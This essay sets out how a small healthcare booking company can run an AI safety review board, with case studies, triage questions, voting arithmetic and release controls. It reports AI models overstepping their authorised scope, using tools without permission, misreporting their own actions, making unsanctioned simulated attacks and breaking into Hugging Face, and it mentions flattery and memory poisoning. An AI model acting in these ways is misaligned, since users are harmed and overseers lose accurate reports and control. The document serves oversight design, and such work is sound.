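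The announcement also made it harder to back down, because a chief executive who has made a public promise must either go ahead or look foolish. A founder who has promised a feature to a clinic faces the same choice. The booking company could bar anyone from announcing, demonstrating or selling a feature with a launch date until the safety board has reviewed it. The sales lead will strongly dislike this rule, but a softer version would let them show the assistant to clinics before the review as long as they don't give a date.

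### Stopped: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at completing long tasks without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) that the model fell short at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users accurately what it had done. It also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

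These faults are worse together, especially in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose main attraction was that people wouldn't need to watch it so closely. If the booking assistant cancelled an appointment without being asked, a receptionist could put it right. But if it also reported that it had only sent a reminder, nobody would know about the cancellation until the patient turned up.

Jain also said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe while its own staff were using them, not only once customers had them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

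Kanchwala and Gangwar attribute the decision to OpenAI and the reasons for it to Jain, but they don't say whether Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or Altman made it. This is the best recent example of a company stopping its own release, but it doesn't show whether a review group's power was decisive or the leadership simply agreed with the test results.

Scrapping Astra 6.1 was expensive for OpenAI. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, is unconvinced that the decision was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks it's negligent to let a private company make it alone. The company has strong financial reasons to release the model, and its competitors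 may not hold back.

OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions while working on the failings.

OpenAI had also delayed a release earlier in the year. In August, it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After several weeks of strengthening and testing its protections, OpenAI judged them sufficient and released the model. The pause went as it should, since the team knew what it had to fix and fixed it before launching.

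The two decisions also relied on different kinds of evidence. In August the company acted on a danger it couldn't exclude. In September it could compare the new model with the old one, and OpenAI had only recently reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model at staying within its authorised scope, so a decline was easy to see. Such a comparison is an imperfect test, because the old model may not be very good. The day before Jackson's article appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models.

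After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a launch. Whether that promise led to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is unknown, but under the earlier practice a poor result on deception would mostly have gone into a progress report.

Comparing versions is one of the cheapest checks a small company can run. The booking company can keep its 200 urgent test messages, run them on every new version, and hold any version that does worse than the last, even if it's faster and the clinics prefer it. It should also keep the original pass mark, or a series of small declines could each look acceptable.

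### Small organisations: Tessa and Koko

The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa to people worried about their eating. Researchers had written its answers in advance and tested it in a randomised trial of about 700 women, with encouraging results. A small company called Cass ran the software.

Cass then added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. Cass's chief executive said that the association's contract covered the change. The association said that nobody had told it and that it would never have agreed. Cass made the decision, and the people responsible for the users apparently had no chance to review it. The trial's results remained accurate only for the earlier version of the chatbot.

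In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot Tessa and posted the results. Tessa recommended counting calories and cutting 500 to 1,000 a day, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The National Eating Disorders Association took the chatbot down within about a day. It was also about to close its human helpline, so switching off Tessa left people with less support than they'd had a few months earlier.

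Anyone who rents an AI model or a finished chatbot could end up in the association's position. The booking company should get its supplier to agree in writing to announce changes in advance, and should rerun its own tests regularly in case the supplier forgets.

Koko, a small nonprofit that runs an online peer-support service, tested GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, in messages to about 4,000 people. Volunteers could have the model draft a reply to someone in distress, then edit it or send it unchanged. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the trial publicly in January 2023. Recipients rated the messages written with AI higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half.

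Koko switched the feature off despite its good ratings. Morris explained that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty. As with GPT-4o, the ratings didn't capture something important, but here the person in charge didn't decide based on ratings alone.

The public reaction was mostly about consent. Critics asked whether people in distress had known they were part of an experiment and why no independent ethics committee had reviewed it. Morris replied that the trial would have been exempt from the usual consent requirements and that users knew about the AI, though his first description had led many readers to believe they didn't. Koko itself decided to run the trial, and Morris doesn't describe any separate review beforehand in his public account.

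One outsider, such as a clinician or a former user of the service, would probably have raised the question of consent in an hour-long review before the trial started. The booking company's customers are clinics, so it could easily ask a nurse at one of them to read the assistant's replies before any patient does.

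## Which features should go to the safety board?

A nurse can read through the booking assistant's replies in an hour, but the company can't ask a nurse to do this every time it changes its software. Suppose it ships forty new features and changes a year, and a careful review takes three people three hours each. Reviewing everything would take 360 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's time, while reviewing only the six riskiest would take 54 hours.

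Reviewers who see forty features a year, most of them harmless, will also get used to approving them without reading carefully. So the safety board should see only a few features, and somebody has to choose which ones.

Plain facts about a feature, such as whether it can send emails, are a better basis for deciding what goes to the board than the team's own view of whether the feature is risky, because they are harder to get wrong. The team wants to ship, and even careful people misjudge risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

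### Questions a product manager can answer

A trigger is a property of a feature that sends it to the safety board, or at least to one of the board's members. A product manager should be able to check for triggers in five minutes by answering yes or no to these questions:

1. Does the feature act without a person approving each action?
2. Can it move money, for example by charging a card or issuing a refund?
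3. Does it touch on anyone's health, job, credit or legal position?
4. Will its output reach children or people in distress?
5. Does it handle sensitive data, such as medical records, bank details or private messages?
6. Can it generate the face, body or voice of a real person?
7. Can it do anything that's hard to undo?
8. Could it fall into a category that the law bans or treats as high-risk?

"I don't know" counts as a yes.

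The fourth question asks about the output because of cases like Koko's, where volunteers used the AI tool and the people in distress only received the messages. Koko and the eating disorder chatbot Tessa would both have got a yes here. (That isn't strong evidence for the list, since it's easy to write questions that catch cases everyone already knows about.)

The manager should answer based on what people are likely to do with the feature, not just its intended purpose. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), nearly one in five health-related conversations with its Copilot assistant involve someone assessing their own symptoms. Patients will describe symptoms to the booking assistant too, even if its welcome message says it only handles appointments.

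The seventh question applies to more features than it seems to. For example, the assistant can restore an appointment it cancelled by mistake, but not if another patient has taken the slot.

### Three lanes

If every answer is no, the team does its ordinary testing and can release the feature without review by the safety board.

If any answer is yes, one member of the safety board who isn't building the feature reviews it.

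The full board reviews a feature if it acts without approval or does something hard to undo, and the answer to at least one other question is yes. It also reviews every feature with a yes to question 4, 6 or 8, even if every other answer is no. A person whose face appears in a fake nude was never the app's customer, and a child is unlikely to file a complaint, so the company might not hear about the harm for a long time.

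A feature doesn't go to the full board just because it relates to health. If it did, the booking company would have to convene the board for almost everything it makes.

Here is where eight features would go. Most of them could belong to the booking company.

| Feature | Lane | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search box for the software's help pages | Release freely | Every answer is no. A bad result sends a receptionist to the wrong help page |
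| Tool that drafts marketing copy for the company's own staff to edit | Release freely | Every answer is no, and staff rewrite the text anyway |
| Nightly clean-up that merges duplicate sales contacts | One reviewer | It acts without approval, but staff can reverse a merge. The reviewer should try this before release |
| Summary of a patient's past bookings, for the receptionist | One reviewer | It handles health data, but the receptionist can see the full record beside it |
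| Tool that suggests refunds of missed-appointment fees | One reviewer | It moves money, but only after a member of staff agrees |
| Assistant that answers patients and cancels appointments | Full board | It acts without approval, and some of the patients will be in distress |
| Ranking of applicants for a clinic's vacancies | Full board | It affects people's jobs, and EU law treats it as high-risk |
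| Photo editor that changes the clothes in a picture | Full board | It generates images of real people's bodies, including people who never agreed to it |

If the refund tool paid out by itself, it would go to the full board, because it would then act without approval and move money. A team can therefore get a lighter review by adding a human approval step, which is a good incentive as long as the approver checks each request. Someone with three hundred refunds to approve in a morning won't read them, so the tool should still count as acting without approval.

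Teams don't need to add approval everywhere, though. Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft's office software, shows the user what it's doing but needs explicit approval only for sensitive actions.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI draw the line

Microsoft also sorts its launches with a few factual questions. An employee answers them, and the system automatically picks the requirements that apply. Microsoft has added quality checks on the sorting, presumably because people sometimes get the answers wrong.

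Microsoft requires a Sensitive Uses review if a product meets any one of three criteria, which cover legal status or life chances, injury, and human rights. Its examples are a system that prioritises access to healthcare, a safety alert system in a factory, and image-recognition cameras in public spaces, which could restrict the right to assemble.

The criteria apply to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The booking assistant could qualify for review if it influences which patient gets the next free slot, even though the team might see that as just scheduling.

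More than 30% of the cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents or other partly autonomous software. Nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. These figures cover what staff submitted, whether or not it turned out to be dangerous, but they are still a reason not to exempt custom work. A small company can easily treat a one-off job for a paying clinic as outside the normal process, especially when the clinic wrote the specification.

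OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless the company's existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. That includes all frontier models (OpenAI's most advanced) that it plans to release outside the company, and agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them.

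An existing model also comes back for review when OpenAI changes the conditions of use significantly enough that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework's examples are adding significant new features, letting customers fine-tune the model, and releasing its weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone to run it.

Small updates and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, go to the board only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. A company with this rule has to run at least a quick test on every update, because it can't know about an unexpected gain without testing for it.

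Microsoft's criteria are the better guide for choosing which new features to review, because they are about what could happen to a person, and a small company that rents its model rarely changes what the model can do. OpenAI's list is more useful after release, when a small company has to decide whether an old approval still holds. The list may change, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework and, Constantin reports, thinks the framework no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. The new version will probably keep the idea that new conditions can invalidate an old review.

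### When does a change reopen the review?

A change to a released feature is material if it is large enough that the earlier review no longer covers the feature. When a company rents its model, some material changes come from the supplier and others from the company's own staff.

The board should reopen its review of a feature whenever a new tool lets the feature take an action or read data that the reviewers didn't consider. Suppose the booking assistant could only read the calendar, and an engineer now lets it edit the calendar too. The model and chat window are the same, but a mistake that used to produce a wrong answer can now cause a missed appointment. Microsoft likewise argues that an agent's risk increasingly depends on how its builders combine models with tools and what permissions they grant.

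The board should reopen its review if the assistant starts to remember patients from one conversation to the next. The company would then be storing medical details that it didn't keep before, and a misunderstanding in March could affect an answer in June. Attackers can also trick a system into storing false information, which Microsoft's testers call memory poisoning. If the assistant only remembers a little more of the current conversation, rerunning the tests is enough.

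A new user group should reopen the review if it changes any answer to the eight questions. A second physiotherapy clinic probably won't change any, but a children's clinic will. A new language should also reopen the review, because a filter that catches "chest pain" in English may miss it in Polish.

A new model version from the supplier is the hardest case to handle. New versions come too often for the full board to meet about each one, and the company may not control the timing, since suppliers eventually retire old versions. Instead, the company should rerun its saved tests and have one reviewer read a sample of conversations. The review reopens only if the new version does worse than the old one, misses the pass mark, or can do something new that matters for this feature. The reviewer is needed because automated tests can miss problems. Those for the GPT-4o update in April 2025 looked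 good, but the model still flattered people.

Prompts change even more often, and a change that removes a limit should reopen the review even if it looks trivial. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent emailed ineligible people far more often when the prompt didn't spell out who was eligible. For other wording changes, the saved tests are enough.

### What the law adds to the list

Most product managers don't know which uses of AI the law restricts, so they need a one-page list from a lawyer to answer the eighth question. For a company that sells in the EU, the list should start with the AI Act.

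The Act bans some uses of AI outright. For example, a company may not use AI to manipulate people, or to exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also may not use AI to infer the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons. The safety board can't approve a banned feature, however good the safeguards are. Its job is to find out whether a ban applies, which may mean paying for an hour of legal advice.

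According to the European Commission, a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary pictures of people into fake nudes, applies from December 2, 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. If users of a general photo editor can produce such images by typing a request, its makers should ask a lawyer how far the ban reaches, and block those requests in the meantime.

The Act allows high-risk uses but attaches extra duties to them. These uses include recruiting and managing workers, scoring credit, and deciding who gets into a school or receives public benefits. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses to December 2, 2027, and for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028.

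The booking company's assistant could fall into one of the categories, even though the company only arranges appointments. The high-risk uses include systems that triage patients in emergency healthcare, and the assistant decides which messages go to a nurse as urgent. It could also count as a medical device, depending on what the company says it is for. Neither classification is certain, which is why the question is worded with "could".

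The company should send these features to the safety board now, without waiting for the later dates. An unfair ranking hurts a job applicant just as much in 2026 as in 2028, and a feature that launches this month will probably still be running when the duties begin.

### Can a questionnaire decide by itself?

Meta has taken the use of questionnaires much further. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents showing the company's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so. People still review some projects,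 including those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides when to ask for a human review.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited the ones no person had assessed. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected more strongly in an interview with the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, summarised in its article *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. People write the rules in advance, for instance on when a product must delete data, and the system applies them. Issues that the system flags, or that the rules don't cover, go to a person.

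The critics doubted that the risks were low. Allyn and Bond saw documents showing that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that privacy isn't the main thing Meta judges them on. Allyn and Bond add that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger accepted that automation could streamline reviews, but said that self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

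The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and whether a system that applies written rules is "making decisions" is mostly a question of wording. Who can insist on a human review matters more. If only the product team can, the reviewers depend on the people they are supposed to check. It also matters whether the reviewers can still stop anything. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites an earlier report in *The Information* that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

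Meta has since defended the results. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) says that AI does a first pass in most cases and experts double-check it, and that the company carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. Protti, who runs product compliance at Meta, calls the outcomes "dramatically better" but gives no figures on how many risks the system misses. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that Meta has also cut more than 100 privacy and risk jobs, which presumably leaves fewer experts to double-check the AI. Protti told staff in a memo, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, that automation meant the company needed fewer people in some areas.

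Sherman is right that it makes sense to write down the easy decisions in advance, as the eight questions do. But the booking company has only forty sets of answers a year, so it doesn't need an AI system to read them. A member of the safety board can read each set in two minutes and ask for a review even if every answer is no.

### Doubtful cases and ways around the questions

When it's unclear which lane a feature belongs in, the team building it shouldn't decide. OpenAI leaves unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group. A small company can give the job to one named member of its safety board, with a deadline of one working day. If that person is building the feature, another member decides. The named member should be able to move a feature to a stricter lane alone but need a colleague's agreement to move it to a lighter one, because an unnecessary review wastes a few hours, while a missed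 one could end with a patient getting dangerous advice.

Some teams will avoid review, often without meaning to, by splitting a feature into small changes. In March the booking company releases a tool that sorts patients' messages for the receptionist. In April the tool starts to draft replies, and in May it sends the simple ones by itself. Each change looks minor, but together they give the clinics an assistant that answers patients unsupervised, which nobody proposed. To prevent this, the product manager should answer the questions for the whole feature as it will be after the change, including anything that receives its output, and mention what the team plans to add over the next few months.

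Relabelling is even easier. A team can call a launch a "pilot", as may have happened with GPT-4 in India, or call a new feature a "prompt tweak". An internal agent with access to the patient database can leak as much as a public one, but "internal tool" is a tempting label because no customer will see the agent. None of the eight questions is about what the team calls the feature, and a reviewer should ignore the name too.

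The safety board can catch some of this by borrowing Meta's idea of an audit. Once a quarter, a member picks three features that the company released freely and answers the eight questions again without looking at the original answers. The member should pick from the engineers' record of releases, because a team that never answered the questions won't appear anywhere else. If the answers differ, the team may have been hiding something, but more often the question was probably unclear and needs rewriting.

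## Who sits on the safety board, and how is its power made binding?

In a company of twelve, most of the people who could review a feature well are also building or selling the product.

### Choosing the members

Most AI ethics boards have 10 to 20 members, according to Schuett and colleagues. A board that size would include everyone at the booking company. In the US, an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people, must have at least five members under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020). A small company can manage with three, but two would be too few because every disagreement would be a tie.

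These are starting points for three sizes of company:

| Staff | Voting members | Deputies | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15 | Three: an engineer, the head of customer support, and an outsider who knows the users, such as a nurse | A second engineer and a second person from support | Two years, renewable |
| About 50 | Three: a senior engineer, whoever runs security, and an outsider | One for each inside member, from a different team | Two years, renewable, ending in different years |
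| About 150 | Five: an engineer, a security specialist, someone from customer support, a lawyer or compliance officer, and an outsider | One for each inside member, from a different team | Two years, renewable twice |

A company of 50 has more people to choose from than a company of 15, so it can pick board members who are less involved in the features they review. It doesn't need more votes on the board than the smaller company does.

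Someone on the board has to be able to read the assistant's prompt and logs and work out what it can do. Someone else should know what patients write, which support staff see every day and engineers mostly don't. Every member has to be willing to tell the founder no, which is hard to check in advance. Schuett and colleagues expect senior people to find it easier to get information and influence decisions. In a start-up, that may mean choosing the engineer everyone listens to, even though that engineer is unlikely to have the most free time.

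The founder shouldn't sit on the board. The founder has a separate say over the release, and the other members would probably wait to hear the founder's opinion before giving their own.

Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members. But a board of only three people could easily become a group of friends this way. A small company could instead have the directors appoint each new member with the agreement of the remaining board members. The directors should be able to remove a member only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as breaking confidentiality, and never for how the member voted.

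It is easy to forget to appoint deputies, but a safety board needs them to step in when a member is unavailable or has helped to build the feature under review. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, studied data protection officers, whom many organisations must appoint to monitor their use of personal data. EDPB (2024) describes regulators' concern that many officers had no deputy, so the work could stop when the officer was ill, on leave or worn out. Even in the private sector, only about 56% of officers had one.

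Members also need time. The EU's guidelines on data protection officers, by a group of regulators called WP29, recommend setting aside a percentage of a part-time officer's hours for the role. At the booking company, the full reviews alone would take each member about 18 hours a year. If those hours aren't in the job description, members will do the reviews badly, after their other work.

### Nobody votes on their own feature

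In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a company removed its data protection officer, who also chaired the works council that represents its staff, and argued that the two roles conflicted. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a data protection officer can have a second role, but that there may be a conflict if that role involves deciding the objectives and methods of using personal data, since the officer has to review those independently. It left the German courts to apply this test to the facts.

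The same test works for a safety board, so whoever decides what the assistant does, or how it does it, shouldn't also judge whether it's safe. WP29's examples of conflicting positions include the chief executive and the heads of marketing and IT, along with more junior staff who make the same kind of decision.

This test would rule out nearly everyone at the booking company if it were applied to the whole product. Applying it to one feature at a time is more practical, as IRBs do with research projects. An IRB member with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review, except to provide information that the board asks for. So the engineer who wrote the assistant's prompt can explain it to the safety board and answer questions, then leave the room while the deputy votes.

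A board member should not review a feature if they wrote its code or prompt, managed someone who did, promised it to a customer, or have a bonus that depends on its launch. Share ownership is harder to rule on, because everyone at a start-up may own shares, and excluding all shareholders could leave no one to review the feature.

A rule against conflicts of interest needs someone to check that it is followed. The law forbids such conflicts for data protection officers, yet in seven countries, more than 20% of respondents to the EDPB's survey placed their officer in top management, where an officer is likely to make the decisions that need reviewing.

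### One member from outside

An outsider doesn't depend on the founder for a salary or a promotion. Schuett and colleagues describe elaborate ways to arrange this independence, including a separate non-profit or company that contracts with the AI developer. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, works through a trust and a company and has an annual budget of $20 million. But the developer can also contract directly with individuals, and a small company needs only one outsider.

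Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 a year for attending both official meetings, excluding travel. The booking company would need a nurse for about 18 hours of full reviews a year, which would cost $3,600 at an assumed $200 an hour. It could ask for a volunteer, but an unpaid member with a busy job will probably be the first to miss a meeting.

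Confidentiality is usually the founder's first objection. A contract can deal with most of it, and the company can use invented patients in its tests so that the nurse never sees real medical records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets similar terms for the outside experts who review its risk reports. They may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish their concerns, including about Anthropic's conduct. A small company might not want to go that far, but its contract should at least leave the outsider free to contact any director or a regulator.

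Anthropic also has a useful test of independence. Its reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. They also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. The founder's old colleague who owns 1% of the shares would fail this test. A nurse at a customer's clinic would probably pass, but shouldn't come from the clinic that is waiting for the assistant.

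Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use money as leverage over its board, and note that Meta funds its trust several years ahead. The booking company could pay the nurse's fee at the start of each year, so that it can't withhold the money after a vote it dislikes.

Outsiders take longer to get information and to learn how the company works, so it makes sense to have two insiders beside them. They can also be hard to reach. BSI's *Manufacturers who need to appoint a person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC)* suggests contract terms for outside compliance staff at medical-device makers, such as naming a deputy or giving notice of any absence longer than two business days. Both terms would suit a safety board that may have to meet at a day's notice.

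### Can one member pause a release?

Suppose the three board members have read the test results, and one thinks the assistant is dangerous. The company could let any one member pause a release, or require a majority.

Some arithmetic helps here. Assume that each member spots a real problem 60% of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless feature 10% of the time. Assume also that they judge independently, so one member's opinion doesn't affect another's. (These figures are made up, and no company knows its own.)

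If any one member can pause a feature, a real problem gets through only when all three members miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the board catches 93.6% of real problems. But the chance that no member raises a false alarm about a harmless feature is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the board wrongly pauses 27.1% of harmless features.

Under a majority vote, at least two of the three members have to spot the problem. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%, and the chance that all three do is 21.6%, for a total of 64.8%. The same calculation gives a 2.8% chance of a false alarm.

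The better rule depends on how much worse a missed problem is than an unnecessary pause. If the board reviews 20 features over about three years and five have a real problem, the one-member rule would catch between four and five of those and wrongly pause about four of the other 15. A majority rule would catch about three and hardly ever pause a harmless feature. The one-member rule would therefore cause about two and a half unnecessary pauses for each extra problem it caught. That is worthwhile if the problem is a patient with chest pain waiting until Thursday, but not if it's a clumsy reminder email.

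Under the one-member rule, a larger board pauses more features, including harmless ones. Five members of the same quality would catch 99% of real problems but wrongly pause 41% of harmless features, which is another reason to keep the board small.

### When members think alike

The three members won't really judge independently, because they watch the same demonstration, read the same test report and work for the same founder. If the engineer who ran the tests forgot to try messages in Polish, all three will probably miss any fault that appears only in Polish.

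Three members who always agree are no better than one. The middle row of this table shows the result if they judge as one person half the time and independently the other half.

| How the members judge | Real problems caught if one member can pause | Harmless features paused if one member can pause | Real problems caught by majority | Harmless features paused by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 93.6% | 27.1% | 64.8% | 2.8% |
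| As one person half of the time | 76.8% | 18.6% | 62.4% | 6.4% |
| Always as one person | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

When board members tend to agree with each other, a rule that lets any one member pause a feature loses much of its ability to catch problems, and majority rule loses its protection against false alarms. A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

The company can make members' judgments more independent without hiring anyone. Each member can write down a view before the meeting, and the most senior member can speak last. Members can also check different things. The engineer can try to break the assistant while the head of support reads fifty conversations and the nurse checks the urgent messages.

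The arithmetic also leaves out discussion. A member who finds that the assistant told someone with chest pain to wait until Thursday can show the others the conversation, and most people would change their minds.

A good compromise is therefore to let any member stop the release for up to two working days while the others look at the specific concern. A majority of the full board then decides whether to keep the pause.

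The members have to gather new evidence during the two days. If they vote again on what they already knew, the result is majority rule with a delay, and the board again catches only 64.8% of real problems. If a closer look instead leads them to keep 90% of the justified pauses and lift 80% of the mistaken ones, the board would catch about 84% of real problems and wrongly keep about 5% of harmless features paused. Another 22% of harmless features would be released up to two days late. These figures are assumptions too, but a two-day delay is minor compared with that improvement.

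If the members don't vote in time, the pause should continue. Otherwise, anyone who wanted the launch could end the pause by being slow to answer emails. A tie should also keep the pause in place. The founder should be able to call the meeting, with deputies filling any empty seats. Two people should be enough for a vote, since Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that needs too many members present may be unable to decide anything.

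The US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lets a single experienced IRB reviewer approve low-risk research or require changes to it, but only the full board can reject it. The booking company can use the same rule for features that go to just one reviewer.

### Who has the last word?

Suppose that the full board votes to keep the pause and the founder still wants to launch.

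There is a serious case for letting the founder decide. If the assistant harms a patient, the clinics, the directors and perhaps a court will want an explanation from the founder, not from the head of support. The founder may also know things that the reviewers don't, for instance that the company has four months of cash left and this launch will pay the salaries. Reviewers who wrongly block a feature don't have to find that money. And when two parties share a decision, each can blame the other afterwards. OpenAI's rule that its leadership decides follows this logic, and so does European privacy law. WP29 says that the organisation remains responsible for following the law, and that the data protection officer's independence doesn't include the power to decide for it.

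The opposing view is that a safety board can't stop a launch if the founder is free to ignore it. The board's power matters only when the founder wants to launch and the board doesn't. If the board can only advise, the one option it has left at that point is to resign, as Axon's board found.

The EDPB's survey gives some idea of how well advice works. It drew 17,490 responses, mostly from organisations rather than officers. In the median country, 54% of respondents thought their organisation followed the officer's advice "very well", and very few said it was followed poorly. On average, organisations rated themselves more highly than officers did, at 61% against 47%. Advice does have an effect, then, but only about 35% reported always writing down their reasons for not following it, and the survey can't show whether the rejected advice was the advice that mattered.

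The argument from accountability is right that the founder should carry the responsibility, but that doesn't mean the founder should be able to act alone and in secret. Founders are more accountable if they have to sign an override than if they can quietly forget what the safety board recommended.

The booking company could therefore allow overrides but make them slow and visible. The founder would write down the reasons and send them to every director and the safety board. The override would take effect one working day after the directors receive the reasons, so any of them could call a meeting first. For features that could kill or seriously injure someone, the company could let only the directors override the safety board.

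A founder who controls the directors' votes can still abolish the safety board at any time, and in a ten-person company the founder may be the majority shareholder. The outside member will at least find out, and the founder will have to give reasons in writing.

### Why the decision isn't legally binding

A legally binding promise normally needs somebody who can enforce it, but the safety board is part of the company, and a company can't usefully sue itself. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Managers can also disband the board at any time.

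An external board can have a contract that penalizes the company for ignoring its decisions, but the company can still pay the penalty and launch the feature. When Schuett and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper, they knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board. They expected most companies to refuse to give up that much power.

The nearest substitute for a small company is a resolution of the directors. The chief executive answers to them, so breaking the resolution means disobeying the people who can replace the chief executive. It can be short:

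> The directors establish a safety board and appoint its members. No feature that needs a safety review may reach any customer until the safety board, or its assigned reviewer, approves it. The chief executive may override a pause only in writing, with reasons, and the override takes effect one working day after every director receives it. Nobody will lose pay, position or prospects for a vote, a pause or an honest report.

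The directors can repeal this later, but they would have to do it openly and on the record. Schuett and colleagues suggest a stronger rule for external boards that an internal one could also use, where the directors can override the safety board only with at least the same share of votes as the board's own decision had. If all three members voted to pause, every director would have to vote to release.

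The company can also let clinics enforce the promise by committing in its contracts with them to release no patient-facing assistant without its safety board's approval. Skipping the board would then be a breach of contract, and the clinics would have a reason to ask whether the board had approved a release. The sales lead might like this, since some clinics would see it as a selling point.

### A lock on the release

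Release permissions can enforce a resolution even if people forget it on launch day. These settings determine who can release new software to customers, and many engineering tools can require a named person's approval first. The booking company can set its tools so that the assistant can't go live until a member of the safety board clicks "approve", and so that nobody can approve their own work.

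The lock needs to cover feature flags and prompts as well as code. An engineer may have installed the assistant weeks ago behind a feature flag, in which case the release happens when someone turns the flag on, and a lock on the code won't prevent that. Nor will it stop a product manager from changing the prompt if the prompt sits in a settings page they can edit.

Turning a feature off should never need approval. If the safety board's lock also blocked shutdowns, a dangerous assistant could keep running while the board's members were asleep.

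Somebody will always have administrator rights, and in a small company that's often the founder or the engineer who wants to ship the feature. The company can't entirely remove their ability to bypass the lock, because it may need to fix an urgent fault when no reviewer is available. But it can set the system to email the directors and the outside member whenever anyone uses the bypass, so that it isn't secret.

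### How the law protects other reviewers

Other fields also give reviewers power over people who outrank them, and institutional review boards (IRBs) have the strongest position. Under the HHS rules, a university's officials may reject research that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve research that it hasn't. eCFR's *Review by institution* applies the same restriction to research regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Research under these rules therefore can't proceed without the IRB's approval, even if the board hasn't rejected it.

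An IRB can also suspend research that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm, and it must give its reasons. When it rejects a study, the researcher gets a chance to respond. A safety board should likewise give its reasons and let engineers respond, partly because they will tolerate a pause much better if they can argue with it. Federal regulators can act against a university that ignores its IRB, but a safety board has no such backing, so a founder who ignores it may face no outside penalty.

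The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) protects the data protection officer's independence but gives the officer no veto. The organisation must involve the officer in good time and provide the resources the job needs. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. If the organisation rejects the officer's advice, the Article 29 Working Party (WP29) recommends recording why and letting the officer put the disagreement to top management.

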